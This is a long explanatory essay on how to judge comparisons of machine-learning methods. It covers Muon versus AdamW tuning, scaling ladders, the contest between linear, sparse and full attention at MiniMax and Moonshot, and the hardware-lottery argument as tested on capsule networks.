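Comparing the two versions at a shared setting was misleading because the setting was too strong for both. The best product of learning rate and decay was about a fifth of the shared value for ordinary decay and a quarter for scaled decay. Scaled decay applies only 73% as much decay as ordinary decay over a whole run, so the excessive setting harmed its results less. Turning ordinary decay down would have given much of the same advantage.

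The remaining difference of 0.0026 is probably real, since scaled decay did better with all four seeds, but it is small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0018 to 0.0034, which includes 0.002, the value Xin had set in advance as the smallest difference of practical interest.

Xin repeated the comparison on two larger models, tuning only the product of learning rate and decay. To keep the three sizes comparable, the table also gives the smallest model's result from that simpler search, which is why its surviving share is 10.3% and not 7.4%. Each model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, and the sizes in the table include only those.

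| Active parameters | Advantage before tuning | Advantage after tuning | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10.3% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13.0% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21.3% |

The surviving share doubles, but less than half of that rise comes from a growing real advantage. If the advantage before tuning had stayed at 0.0350, the share for the largest model would have been about 15%. The rest of the rise occurs because the shared setting, though still too strong, was less wrong for larger models. The surviving share therefore depends partly on how bad the original comparison was, so the tuned advantage is the better number to follow as models grow.

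Even that trend is weakly supported. Xin used one seed per setting for the two larger models. The tuned advantage rose by 0.0015 from the smallest model to the largest, only about twice the typical variation between seeds (0.0007). Three of the four best settings for the larger models also lay outside the range Xin had sampled. All of Xin's models are also tiny. Microsoft's model has 80 billion active parameters, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), more than 5,000 times as many as Xin's largest.

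### Why one advantage shrinks with size and the other grows

Wen and colleagues saw Muon's advantage over AdamW shrink as models grew, while Xin saw the advantage of scaled decay increase. These findings don't contradict each other, because Wen and colleagues studied replacing the optimizer and Xin studied adjusting weight decay within Muon. The model sizes don't overlap either, since Xin's largest model has 94 million parameters in total and Wen and colleagues' smallest has 130 million. Xin also converted the advantage into compute only for the smallest model, so the increase at larger sizes, measured in bits per byte, can't be compared directly with a falling speedup.

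But the decline that Wen and colleagues measured may also be partly due to unequal tuning, this time to Muon's disadvantage. Qiu and colleagues trained models of similar design, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly at the smallest size and used formulas to adjust the settings for wider networks. With the right formulas, Muon's speedup stayed near 1.4× at every size. When they kept the settings constant as the models grew, the speedup quickly vanished. When they reduced Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a rule that suits AdamW, the speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1×, close to what Wen and colleagues found.

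For their larger models, Wen and colleagues refitted AdamW's learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size, but only Muon's learning rate, because Muon's other settings had seemed to matter little in the first phase. Qiu and colleagues found that a fixed weight decay coefficient works well for AdamW but can be far from optimal for Muon. Not refitting Muon's weight decay could therefore explain some of the fall to 1.1×. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the two groups also used different data and batch sizes, and Qiu and colleagues trained only on the standard amount of text. Retraining the 1.2-billion-parameter models with Muon's weight decay refitted would test this directly.

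Xin's results also show how easily settings that suit smaller models can be wrong for a larger one. Settings predicted from the two smaller models increased the largest model's loss by up to 0.0020 bits per byte, about 40% of the advantage Xin was trying to measure at that size.

Careful groups can also disagree because they test under different conditions. *Benchmarking Optimizers* (2025), another large comparison, found that two refinements of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference between that result and their own to batch size. The most thoroughly tuned runs in *Benchmarking Optimizers* used at most 100,000 tokens per step, while theirs used at least 400,000, and larger batches favor Muon. They suspect each group chose a batch size to suit its hardware.

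### How Muon got a trial

Muon came out of the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible. Switching from AdamW to Muon improved the record speed by 35% in October 2024. Keller Jordan, who led Muon's development, has little faith in papers about optimizers. "I only trust speedruns," he said, according to the blogger varunneal.

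A contest of this kind guards against weak baselines, because the baseline is the previous record and every competitor has a reason to tune it. If better settings could make AdamW match Muon, somebody could take the record by switching back, since each AdamW step takes less time.

Muon's central idea is to even out updates. In 2022, before Muon, another group proposed an optimizer that did this in much the same way and reported that well-tuned stochastic gradient descent beat it. That comparison was fair, but it tested only one version of the idea. Muon performs two of the steps in the opposite order and uses a much faster calculation.

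The contest model had only 124 million parameters, so the result was only weak evidence about large ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI funded a larger trial. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon's advantage shrank when they moved to larger models and more data. They examined the weights instead of concluding that Muon doesn't scale, found that some were growing too large, and added weight decay. They also noticed that the size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of each matrix, and corrected for that.

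With both fixes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Tuning that favored Muon is unlikely to explain this, because the team searched for AdamW's best settings and reused them for Muon. *Muon* (2025), a later study that also carried settings over from AdamW, reports a similar 48–52%. Both results amount to roughly a 2× speedup, compared with the 1.1× to 1.4× that Wen and colleagues measured, and nobody has fully reconciled the difference.

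Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. It also trained a copy with AdamW and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens. Muon was well ahead on a programming test (37.2 to 29.3), level on general knowledge (60.4 to 60.2) and behind on a set of reasoning problems (43.2 to 45.3). Both runs were unfinished and the learning rate was still high, so this is the sort of comparison Wen and colleagues warn against.

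Other companies adopted Muon anyway. NVIDIA lists Kimi K2, Moonshot's later and much larger model, among those trained with it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. According to Xin, Microsoft used it to train MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16,000 chips for 38 days. Moonshot's second fix also spread. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports a target update size of 0.2 in both Moonlight and Kimi K2 and 0.18 in DeepSeek-V4. PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI, offers the fix as an option.

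Adoption on this scale is evidence that Muon works on large models, and it counts against the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters. It doesn't show how large the advantage is, because a company that trains a model once with Muon has no AdamW version to compare it with. Companies may also choose Muon for other reasons, such as saving memory, since it stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two. Ranganath (2026) argues in *Navigating LLM Valley* that a fair comparison has to include memory, elapsed time and communication between chips as well as loss per token.

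### Reading a comparison

A reader can check most published comparisons with five questions:

1. Which settings did the researchers search, and over what range? "We used standard settings" usually means settings that suit the established method. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the true best may be outside it.
2. Did both methods get the same tuning budget? An equal number of runs may not be enough for a method with more settings to choose. Tuning need not be expensive on small models, and Xin completed all 81 runs on a single older graphics chip.
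3. How many seeds did they use, and is the gap larger than the variation between seeds? One track of the speedrun, which Prime Intellect describes, fixes everything except the optimizer and its settings, and rejects results that could be due to a lucky seed.
4. Did every run reach its planned end? A lead halfway through can reverse when the learning rate falls.
5. Who built the baseline? The inventors of a new method have little reason to strengthen its rival, so a baseline from people who want it to win is more convincing.

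By the time an old method loses a comparison, the people who knew how to tune it may have stopped working on it, and its score may come from someone who ran it once with settings chosen for the winning method. A result like that belongs under "tried inconclusively".

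## Checking whether the trial was large enough to decide

Even a well-tuned comparison shows only which method is better at the model sizes tested. Commercial models are often hundreds of times larger, and the ranking can change as models get larger.

A small trial can make a method look better or worse than it is. In *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a way of passing information between a language model's layers helped less as the models grew or trained for longer. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the standard design with six designs that process long texts with less computation. Some of the six were much worse at using distant parts of a text after a little training, but the gap had nearly closed after a lot more. A team that stopped early would have rejected those designs because they were slow to learn.

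### Scaling ladders

A scaling ladder is a series of training runs of increasing size that researchers use to predict how a method will do at full size. They fit a curve to the small runs and extend it to a size they haven't paid for yet. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, Qiao and colleagues used this curve:

loss = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

Each design has its own fitted values of a, b, α and β. The exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls as the model and its training text grow.

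A curve can match the runs behind it and still predict badly, so Qiao and colleagues held some runs back:

1. They trained all seven designs at four sizes, from 15 million to 104 million parameters, with six amounts of text at each size.
2. They fitted the curve to the three smallest sizes, which gave 18 runs per design.
3. They checked it against the six runs at the fourth size.
4. They extended it to 477 million parameters and trained two of the designs at that size as a further check.

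They did this for two measures. On ordinary loss, the curves for all seven designs nearly coincided. The designs separated only on the second measure, which was how well a model uses distant text. A ladder that tracked loss alone would have missed the difference, however many sizes it included.

### Two curves that cross

In an invented example, method A has a loss of 10·C^(−0.05) and method B has a loss of 12·C^(−0.06), where C is compute relative to the smallest run. B's loss is 20% higher than A's at the smallest run but falls faster as compute increases.

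| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B | B's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 12.00 | 20% |
| 10 | 8.91 | 10.45 | 17% |
| 100 | 7.94 | 9.10 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 7.08 | 7.93 | 12% |
| 1 million | 5.01 | 5.24 | 5% |
| 83 million | 4.02 | 4.02 | None |

The curves cross where 12·C^(−0.06) = 10·C^(−0.05). Rearranging gives C^0.01 = 1.2, so C = 1.2^100, or about 83 million. If the smallest run costs $10, B catches up when a run costs about $830 million, which a large company could pay.

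If B's exponent is 0.058 instead of 0.06, the difference between the exponents falls from 0.01 to 0.008, and C becomes 1.2^125, or about 7.9 billion. The crossing is then 95 times further out, and reaching it would cost $79 billion. With an exponent of 0.062 it would cost only about $40 million, and with 0.05 the curves would never cross.

A short ladder can't distinguish these cases. With runs at only 1 and 10 units of compute, an error of 0.5% in one loss shifts B's estimated exponent by 0.002. Wen and colleagues changed AdamW's loss by twice that error when they adjusted two settings. If the ladder reaches 1,000 units, it takes an error of about 1.4% in an end point to shift the exponent by the same amount. Even then, the prediction assumes that both curves keep their shape as compute grows another 100,000-fold.

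So the team could fairly report that B is worse at every size tested and that the gap is closing. It should not predict the size at which B will win or conclude that B is the inferior method.

Some teams also use ladders to decide what to drop. According to *Inside Kimi Linear*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, Moonshot AI started one new design at about 1 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and required better benchmark scores at each size before moving to the next. This saves a lot of money, but it would eliminate method B at the first step.

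### Full, linear and sparse attention

The long dispute over forms of attention that need less computation shows how hard these judgments are. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the earlier tokens' values using those weights.

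Full attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a text of 1 million. The model also has to store every key and value. The computation and memory required are a serious problem for AI agents, which may work through an entire code repository in one session.

Linear attention replaces the growing store with a grid of numbers, S, whose size is fixed. For each token, the model multiplies the value by the key to form a grid and adds it to S. To look something up, it multiplies S by a query. If the query equals a stored key k₁, and that key has length 1, the result is:

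S·k₁ = v₁ + (k₂·k₁)v₂ + (k₃·k₁)v₃ + …

The first term is the value the model is meant to retrieve. The others are interference from keys that overlap with k₁. Keys at right angles don't interfere, but if each key is a list of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to one another. A long text has far more than 128 tokens.

Newer versions use the limited space better. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) explain two of the improvements in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*. With the "delta rule", the model checks what S already returns for a key and writes only the correction. A forget gate lets old entries fade.

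Sparse attention keeps the separate keys and values but lets each token attend to only some of them. The simplest kind is a sliding window, which covers the most recent tokens. Other kinds learn which tokens to attend to. A hybrid combines layers of full attention with layers of a kind that needs less computation. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats hybrids as a separate category because choosing where to put each kind of layer brings its own problems.

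### Why MiniMax went back

The Chinese company MiniMax used seven layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention in its 456-billion-parameter models, MiniMax-Text-01 and M1. Its next model, M2, came out in October 2025 with full attention in every layer.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining (the main phase of training, on general text), gave the reasons in a blog post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun wrote that the hybrid had looked just as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time and in MiniMax's small-scale runs. At a larger scale, it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", problems in which each step depends on the one before. The team then built a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not know whether that test would still track real performance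 in a larger model, because MiniMax had not run the experiments to find out.

Sun's other main reason was immature software. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but many versions spent their time moving data rather than calculating. They were also more sensitive to rounding, and nobody had worked out how to combine them with two standard ways of saving money. Prefix caching reuses earlier work when a new request begins with the same text. In speculative decoding, the full model checks a quick draft of the next few tokens in one pass. Sun thought all these problems looked solvable.

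The post explains persuasively why MiniMax made its choice, but it is less useful as evidence about linear attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on M2, repeats the point about multi-step reasoning but gives no scores for the linear hybrid. A reader can't tell how large the deficit was, or how much of it remained after the team's repairs.

### The sliding-window tests

The M2 report does include figures for a different design. MiniMax tried many hybrids of full attention and sliding windows at M2's size, about 230 billion parameters. It varied the proportions and the way layers were mixed, and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. These are the scores before fine-tuning:

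| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating a rare language into English from material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translating English into that language | 44.8 | 27.2 |

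A trial can therefore use a model with many parameters and still be too small in another respect. If MiniMax had stopped at 32,000 tokens, it would have seen no difference on the common-words test.

After fine-tuning, the results on shorter texts were mixed. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the hybrid did better on an instruction-following test and two of the seven agent tests. Full attention won the other five, but some of those leads are tiny. On GAIA-103, which has 103 questions, the scores of 53.4 and 51.5 correspond to 55 and 53 correct answers. MiniMax would need nearly 10,000 questions per model to detect a true difference of 2 percentage points four times out of five, assuming the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Sun complains more generally that harder tasks take more compute to produce a statistically significant answer.

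The losses on long texts are too large to dismiss in this way, but they come from models that MiniMax converted after they had already learned with full attention. Sun's explanation is that certain parts of the attention layers, which find and copy information from far back in a text, form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. The team could not leave all of those parts alone because it could not identify them all.

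Qiao and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They trained their hybrids from scratch, then limited how far back each kind of layer could look. Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,000 tokens badly damaged the models' use of distant text, while limiting the layers that use less compute made little difference. A model trained as a hybrid from the start can learn to retrieve distant information in its full-attention layers, but a model converted to a hybrid later may have learned to do this in layers that lose access to that information in the conversion.

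They also found that hybrids with a window of 2,048 tokens learned long-range retrieval more slowly than those with a window of 128. A wide window supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next word, so the full-attention layers get less training in using text from further back. Someone who cautiously tested the idea with a wide window and a short training run would therefore be testing it under nearly the worst conditions. But these models were small and half their layers used full attention, so the results can't rule out the reasoning deficits that MiniMax saw in a model hundreds of times larger.

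The electronics company Xiaomi reached a different conclusion about sliding windows. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that its sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention once they had a learned "attention sink". Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so a token has to draw on something even when its window contains nothing useful. A sink lets the token draw on almost nothing in that case. MiniMax had tried adding sink tokens, a related remedy, and Sun denied that sinks explained its failure. The two companies used different sinks and training procedures, so both could be right about their own models.

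### Moonshot's opposite verdict

Moonshot published its case for linear hybrids in the same month that MiniMax abandoned them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Kimi Linear* that their model was the first linear hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons. Three of every four layers in the model use linear attention with the delta rule and a separate forget gate for each row of the memory grid. MiniMax's older models used a simpler form of linear attention, in which the memory fades at a fixed rate and nothing corrects earlier entries.

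The comparison was unusually favorable to the baseline. Moonshot trained full-attention models at five sizes, searched for the best settings at each, and then trained the hybrids with those same settings. But the runs covered a narrow range, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters and from 39 billion to 128 billion tokens. Compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the largest run used less than nine times as much as the smallest. The hybrid needed about 1.16 times less compute for the same loss, according to a summary of *Kimi Linear*. With curves like those in the invented example, that is a difference of only about 0.7% in loss, which is too small to support a prediction about much larger models.

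Moonshot supplemented the prediction by training a hybrid and a full-attention model, each with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active), on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is about 19 times the compute at the top of the ladder. The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test, compared with 47.2 for full attention. On tests with 128,000 tokens, it averaged 54.5 compared with 52.2. The abstract's claim that the hybrid has a sizable lead on every task is an exaggeration. In the paper's own results, full attention was ahead on two of the long-text benchmarks, LongBench v2 (36.1 to 35.0) and Frames (60.5 to 58.8). Still, Moonshot published scores from a direct comparison, which MiniMax did not do for its linear hybrid at the scale where the deficits appeared.

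But the comparison doesn't contradict MiniMax's experience. MiniMax said the trouble appeared at a larger scale, and its model had more than nine times as many parameters as Moonshot's. The two hybrids also used different kinds of linear attention and kept different amounts of full attention.

That last choice may depend on scale. In the experiments behind *Kimi Linear*, seven linear layers per full-attention layer did worse on unfamiliar text than three, but Moonshot tested this only at the smallest model size in its scaling series. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which describes the Ring-linear models, reports that seven to one works well with large compute budgets. Its fitted curves also show linear hybrids consistently ahead of full attention. But those curves track training loss, and Qiao and colleagues' results show that models with similar loss can differ in how well they use distant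 text.

In July 2026 Moonshot AI took its design to a far larger scale with a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, announced in *Kimi K3* (2026). The abstract of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the number of active parameters at 104 billion. The model again uses linear attention in three of every four attention layers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that at launch it scored 57 on a broad index of AI ability, behind two proprietary models at 60 and 59 but ahead of the next open model at 51.

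K3 shows that a linear hybrid six times the size of MiniMax's model can be among the strongest models in the world. But we can't tell whether linear attention made K3 better, because in its announcement Moonshot compares K3 with other companies' models and its own previous one, not with an otherwise identical model that uses full attention. Moonshot says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as the previous model, but attributes that gain to several changes in design, data and training combined.

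K3 also resolves one of Sun's objections about software. With full attention, a service can store the keys and values for a prompt and reuse them up to any point where two requests diverge. Linear memory changes with every token, so a saved copy is useful only at the exact point where it was saved, and saving a copy at every token would cancel the savings. Chen and colleagues describe how vLLM, a widely used program for running models, compromises by saving a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. Moonshot AI reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work now comes from its cache. The objection about rounding has lasted longer, since Moonshot's code still holds the linear memory in 32-bit numbers, a high precision by current standards.

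### MiniMax's second attempt

MiniMax had not given up on cheaper attention either. In 2026 it released M3, a model of about 428 billion parameters that uses learned sparse attention. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe how it works:

1. The model divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. A small selector scores every earlier token and gives each block the score of its best token.
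3. The selector picks 16 blocks, always including the current one.
4. Ordinary attention runs on those blocks only, so each token consults at most 2,048 others, however long the text is.

The selector either picks a block or doesn't, so it is hard to train for the same reason the on-off units of the 1960s were. Lai and colleagues avoid this problem by training the selector separately to imitate the weights that the main attention gives to the chosen tokens.

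One experiment compared three models of 109 billion parameters, each trained on a total of 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched to sparse attention for the last 400 billion tokens. The model that used sparse attention almost from the start scored 67.2 on MMLU, against 67.0 for the full-attention model, and 77.5 against 75.0 on retrieval from texts of 32,000 tokens.

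The converted model is the better comparison with MiniMax's failed sliding windows. After extra training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on a set of tests with 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. On another set, it scored 0.6 points lower than full attention overall and 2.1 points lower on tasks that involve finding and ranking documents. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in long-text retrieval remains. Even so, conversion reduced performance far less here than it had with sliding windows, probably because the selector can still reach any part of the text.

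At 1 million tokens, sparse attention cut the attention compute per token by a factor of 28, but the measured speedup was 14-fold for reading a prompt and nearly 8-fold for writing a reply. Lai and colleagues say they chose sparse attention partly because it can reuse existing software and hardware, which was the subject of the other half of Sun's complaint.

### Which claim failed

| Design | Cheaper layers | Largest comparison with full attention | Result |
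|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | Linear, with simple fading | No scores published at full size | Worse at multi-step reasoning, according to MiniMax |
| Sliding-window tests for M2 | Recent tokens only, after conversion | 230 billion parameters | Mixed on short texts, much worse on long ones |
| Kimi Linear | Linear, with delta rule and fine-grained forgetting | 48 billion parameters | Ahead on most tests |
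| MiniMax Sparse Attention | Learned choice of blocks | 109 billion parameters | About level |

MiniMax's published scores refute the claim that converting a large full-attention model to the sliding-window hybrids MiniMax tried preserves its performance on long texts. The claim is narrow, but MiniMax tested it at full size, with many variants and a lot of training. Its account of Text-01 is also evidence against the common assumption that a hybrid that matches full attention on standard benchmarks will match it on everything else.

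The broader claim, that some form of efficient attention can replace most full attention in a large model, has not been refuted. Some of the best evidence for it comes from MiniMax itself, eight months after M2. Sun had not disputed the claim, and wrote only that efficient attention had "some way to go" before it could definitively win.

Linear hybrids have passed a fair trial at 48 billion parameters. Above that, the only evidence is one company's report of a weakness and another company's very successful model, and neither company published an otherwise identical full-attention model for comparison. None of these results supports dropping full attention altogether. Tan and colleagues surveyed 59 model releases up to September 2026 and found that designs were still diversifying, but that high-performing models still retrieved individual tokens directly. K3 keeps full attention in a quarter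 of its attention layers. According to Chen and colleagues, a Moonshot researcher explained that the company had not found anything better for those layers and did not want to change too many things at once.

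## Checking whether hardware, software and habit decided the outcome

Immature software was one of MiniMax's reasons for dropping linear attention, and it can also end a research direction before anyone runs a large trial. Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

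### How the lottery works

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. No entry in the result depends on any other, so a chip with many simple processing units can calculate many entries at once. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games, have thousands of these units, while an ordinary processor (CPU) has a few powerful cores that are better at varied, step-by-step work. Hooker gives the example of a network that learned to recognize cats. Training it took 16,000 CPU cores in 2012, and a year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

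The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. One method becomes dominant, and engineers optimize chips and software libraries for its operations.
2. A rival that relies on other operations runs slowly on those chips, even if it needs less arithmetic.
3. Researchers who study the rival get through fewer experiments, at smaller sizes, so they tune it less well and find fewer improvements.
4. The rival scores badly, more researchers leave, and engineers have even less reason to support it.

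Programming languages can have the same effect. LISP and Prolog, long the standard AI languages, suited logical expressions and made neural networks awkward to write. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Google DeepMind engineers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg describe the resulting deadlock, in which an unusual kind of chip lacks support because nobody uses it, and that lack of support keeps people from using it.

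*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the loop can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already run well. Its example of a method the loop may disadvantage is text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it. The example fits poorly because most text diffusion models are themselves transformers (the attention-based networks behind today's language models) and use the same matrix multiplications.

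If all four steps hold, a rival's bad scores are weak evidence against it. They are not evidence for it either, because a bad idea can also run slowly. The size of the slowdown matters, and so does whether it can account for the scores. Researchers have studied both questions for capsule networks, one of Hooker's modern examples.

### How much slower capsules ran

The standard network for images, the convolutional neural network (CNN), slides small filters across a picture. Each unit outputs one number for how strongly a feature is present. A capsule outputs a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents the object or part's position, size and angle. Researchers hoped a network would learn how parts make up wholes, and so recognize a face from an unfamiliar viewpoint because the nose and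 mouth are still in the right places relative to each other.

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton built the first widely used version, CapsNet, in 2017. It decides which parts belong to which whole by "routing by agreement":

1. Each lower capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the vector of each higher capsule.
2. Each higher capsule adds up these predictions, using adjustable weights, and "squashes" the total to a length below 1.
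3. The program increases the weight of predictions that agree with the total.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, three times in the original design.

Standard libraries had no fast code for several of these operations. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, reported that a convolutional version of capsules ran reasonably efficiently on CPUs but caused problems on GPUs and other accelerators. A GPU runs each operation with a small program called a kernel, and experts tune the common kernels by hand. Tools that write new kernels automatically were unreliable. In one test, a tool searched for an hour and its kernel for an ordinary convolution was still eight times slower than the hand-tuned one. For capsules, the easiest and fastest solution was to build them from existing library operations, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary.

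Other groups measured which parts of capsule networks took the most time. *CapsAcc* (2018), a design for a dedicated capsule chip, reports that the final capsule layer took about ten times as long on a GPU as the layers before it. *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019) found that routing took an average of 74.62% of the running time of trained capsule networks. Processing more images at once, which usually makes GPUs more efficient, did not help.

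Routing took 74.62% of the running time, so eliminating that time entirely would make the networks at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7462) = 3.9 times as fast. These networks were small, and routing's share generally grew with network size, so the slowdown would probably have been worse for large ones. Still, a fourfold slowdown would inconvenience a research group without preventing its work.

Programmers could also remove some of the slowdown. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) combined automatically generated kernels with better ordinary code and made training 2.2 times as fast and the trained network 3.8 times as fast. The work was laborious because they had to write the calculations for training by hand, and the tool that generated the kernels hung on one of the main operations. They also found errors in popular public versions of CapsNet. One computed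 the first capsule layer incorrectly, and another, the most popular version in PyTorch, computed the training error from the wrong values. Anyone who got a poor score with that code could have wrongly blamed the idea.

### Whether faster chips would have saved them

*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that CapsNet matched the best results on handwritten digits with fewer parameters than comparable networks, and that it drew a lot of follow-up work. Researchers tried at least half a dozen other routing methods. So the direction received many attempts despite the slow software, although most of them were small.

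Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 versions of CapsNet to find out whether it did what its designers intended. They used distorted digits and small color photographs, and found three faults:

- Routing hardly depended on the picture. In a network with 16 capsules per layer, a capsule in the second or third layer effectively chose among fewer than two destinations. If the network were sorting parts into wholes, the choice should change with the image.
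- Many capsules died, meaning that they stopped responding to any image. In the same network, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer were dead. Training changes a capsule's weights in proportion to its output, and the correction that reaches the capsule is in proportion to its weights. Once both are near zero, neither can recover.
- Accuracy improved when the experimenters switched routing off and gave every connection the same fixed weight.

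The third result is the strongest evidence against the hardware explanation. Routing was the slow part, and the networks were more accurate without it, so a faster chip would have sped up the networks with routing without making them more accurate.

Capsules also needed a lot of arithmetic. For a layer with n vectors of d numbers each, the work grows as n²d² in routing and as n²d + nd² in attention. With 1,000 vectors of 16 numbers, that is about 256 million against 16 million. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the 16-fold difference is only a rough guide, but it does not depend on which chip is used.

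The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues found reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The best transformers and CNNs reached about 90%, but they had far larger training budgets, which makes the comparison less useful.

A small experiment avoids the limits of both speed and budget. In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) generated simple pictures of lines, characters and words, so that they knew the true parts of every object. They trained CapsNet and a small modern CNN on between 100 and 60,000 images, with 5,000 training steps each. The CNN was much more accurate on the smaller sets, even though capsules were supposed to be good at learning from few examples. When both networks received information about the parts that another network had already extracted, they did about equally well. CapsNet's main weakness was therefore in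 finding parts in the pixels, and it was no better than a CNN at assembling them.

The comparison was slightly uneven, since the CNN included several improvements from after 2017 and CapsNet was the original design. But Mitterreiter and colleagues, using different methods, had reached much the same diagnosis. They also found a problem in the first capsule layer, where every capsule responded to every image, whatever parts the image contained.

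CapsNet's routing belongs under "refuted within a stated scope". Mitterreiter and colleagues limit their conclusion to CapsNet and similar forms of routing, and say only that CapsNet is not a sufficient implementation of the capsule idea. The broader idea, that a vision network should represent parts and wholes explicitly, has been tried inconclusively. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) notes that capsules still had the best results on toy datasets that test unfamiliar viewpoints. But OATML's *Are capsules a good idea?* (2020), by an Oxford researcher who built a probabilistic version, describes conceptual problems with the idea itself, which better hardware would not fix.

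Part of the capsule idea may survive in attention. When Levi and van der Wilk supplied the true parts directly, an attention-based network with at least two layers assembled them with less than a tenth of the error of the alternatives they tried, which did not include CapsNet. A small group of researchers still works on capsules themselves. *MSPCaps* (2025) proposes a new capsule network for recognizing images, and *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) lists uses such as segmenting medical scans.

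### Habits and standards of success

Researchers can also favor a method because they have built their skills and standards around it. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that commitment to one type of model influences which problems researchers choose, which solutions they consider and which tools they build. It also influences how they measure success, so there is no neutral standard for comparing two types of model.

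Dotan and Milli's case study is the 2012 ImageNet competition, from which many people date the rise of deep learning. AlexNet, the only deep neural network entered that year, misclassified 16.4% of the pictures, about 10 percentage points fewer than the runner-up. They ask why this contest mattered so much when another team's neural networks had won four vision competitions in the previous 16 months. One difference was that ImageNet was much larger, with about 1.46 million images in 2010, while the older and better-established PASCAL contest had 19,737. They argue that after 2012 the field came to judge methods mainly under the conditions that suit deep learning, with plentiful data and compute.

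This explains why other strengths, such as learning from little data, went out of fashion, but it doesn't show that AlexNet won because its supporters had chosen the test. The competition had run for two years with no deep learning entries, so the researchers AlexNet beat had accepted the same test. A method has a good claim to have won on merit if it wins by a standard its rivals chose before they knew the result. The claim is stronger if the method also wins where its rival should be strong, as the CNN did against CapsNet on small datasets.

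Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, put more weight on how hard it is to switch methods. People have spent years building software for neural networks and learning how to get good results from them. A researcher who tries something else has worse tools, less sense of what to fix and a smaller audience. Each year of investment in the dominant method makes it harder to leave. This is path dependence, which means that where a field ends up depends on early choices that may have been partly accidental.

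Their best example involves transformers, which overtook CNNs on image tasks. Some of the advantage came from engineering improvements unrelated to attention, and when researchers added some of these to an older CNN design, it became competitive on large image datasets. This supports the charge that people had given attention too much credit. It also shows that the field was not completely locked in, since researchers did go back and test the older design.

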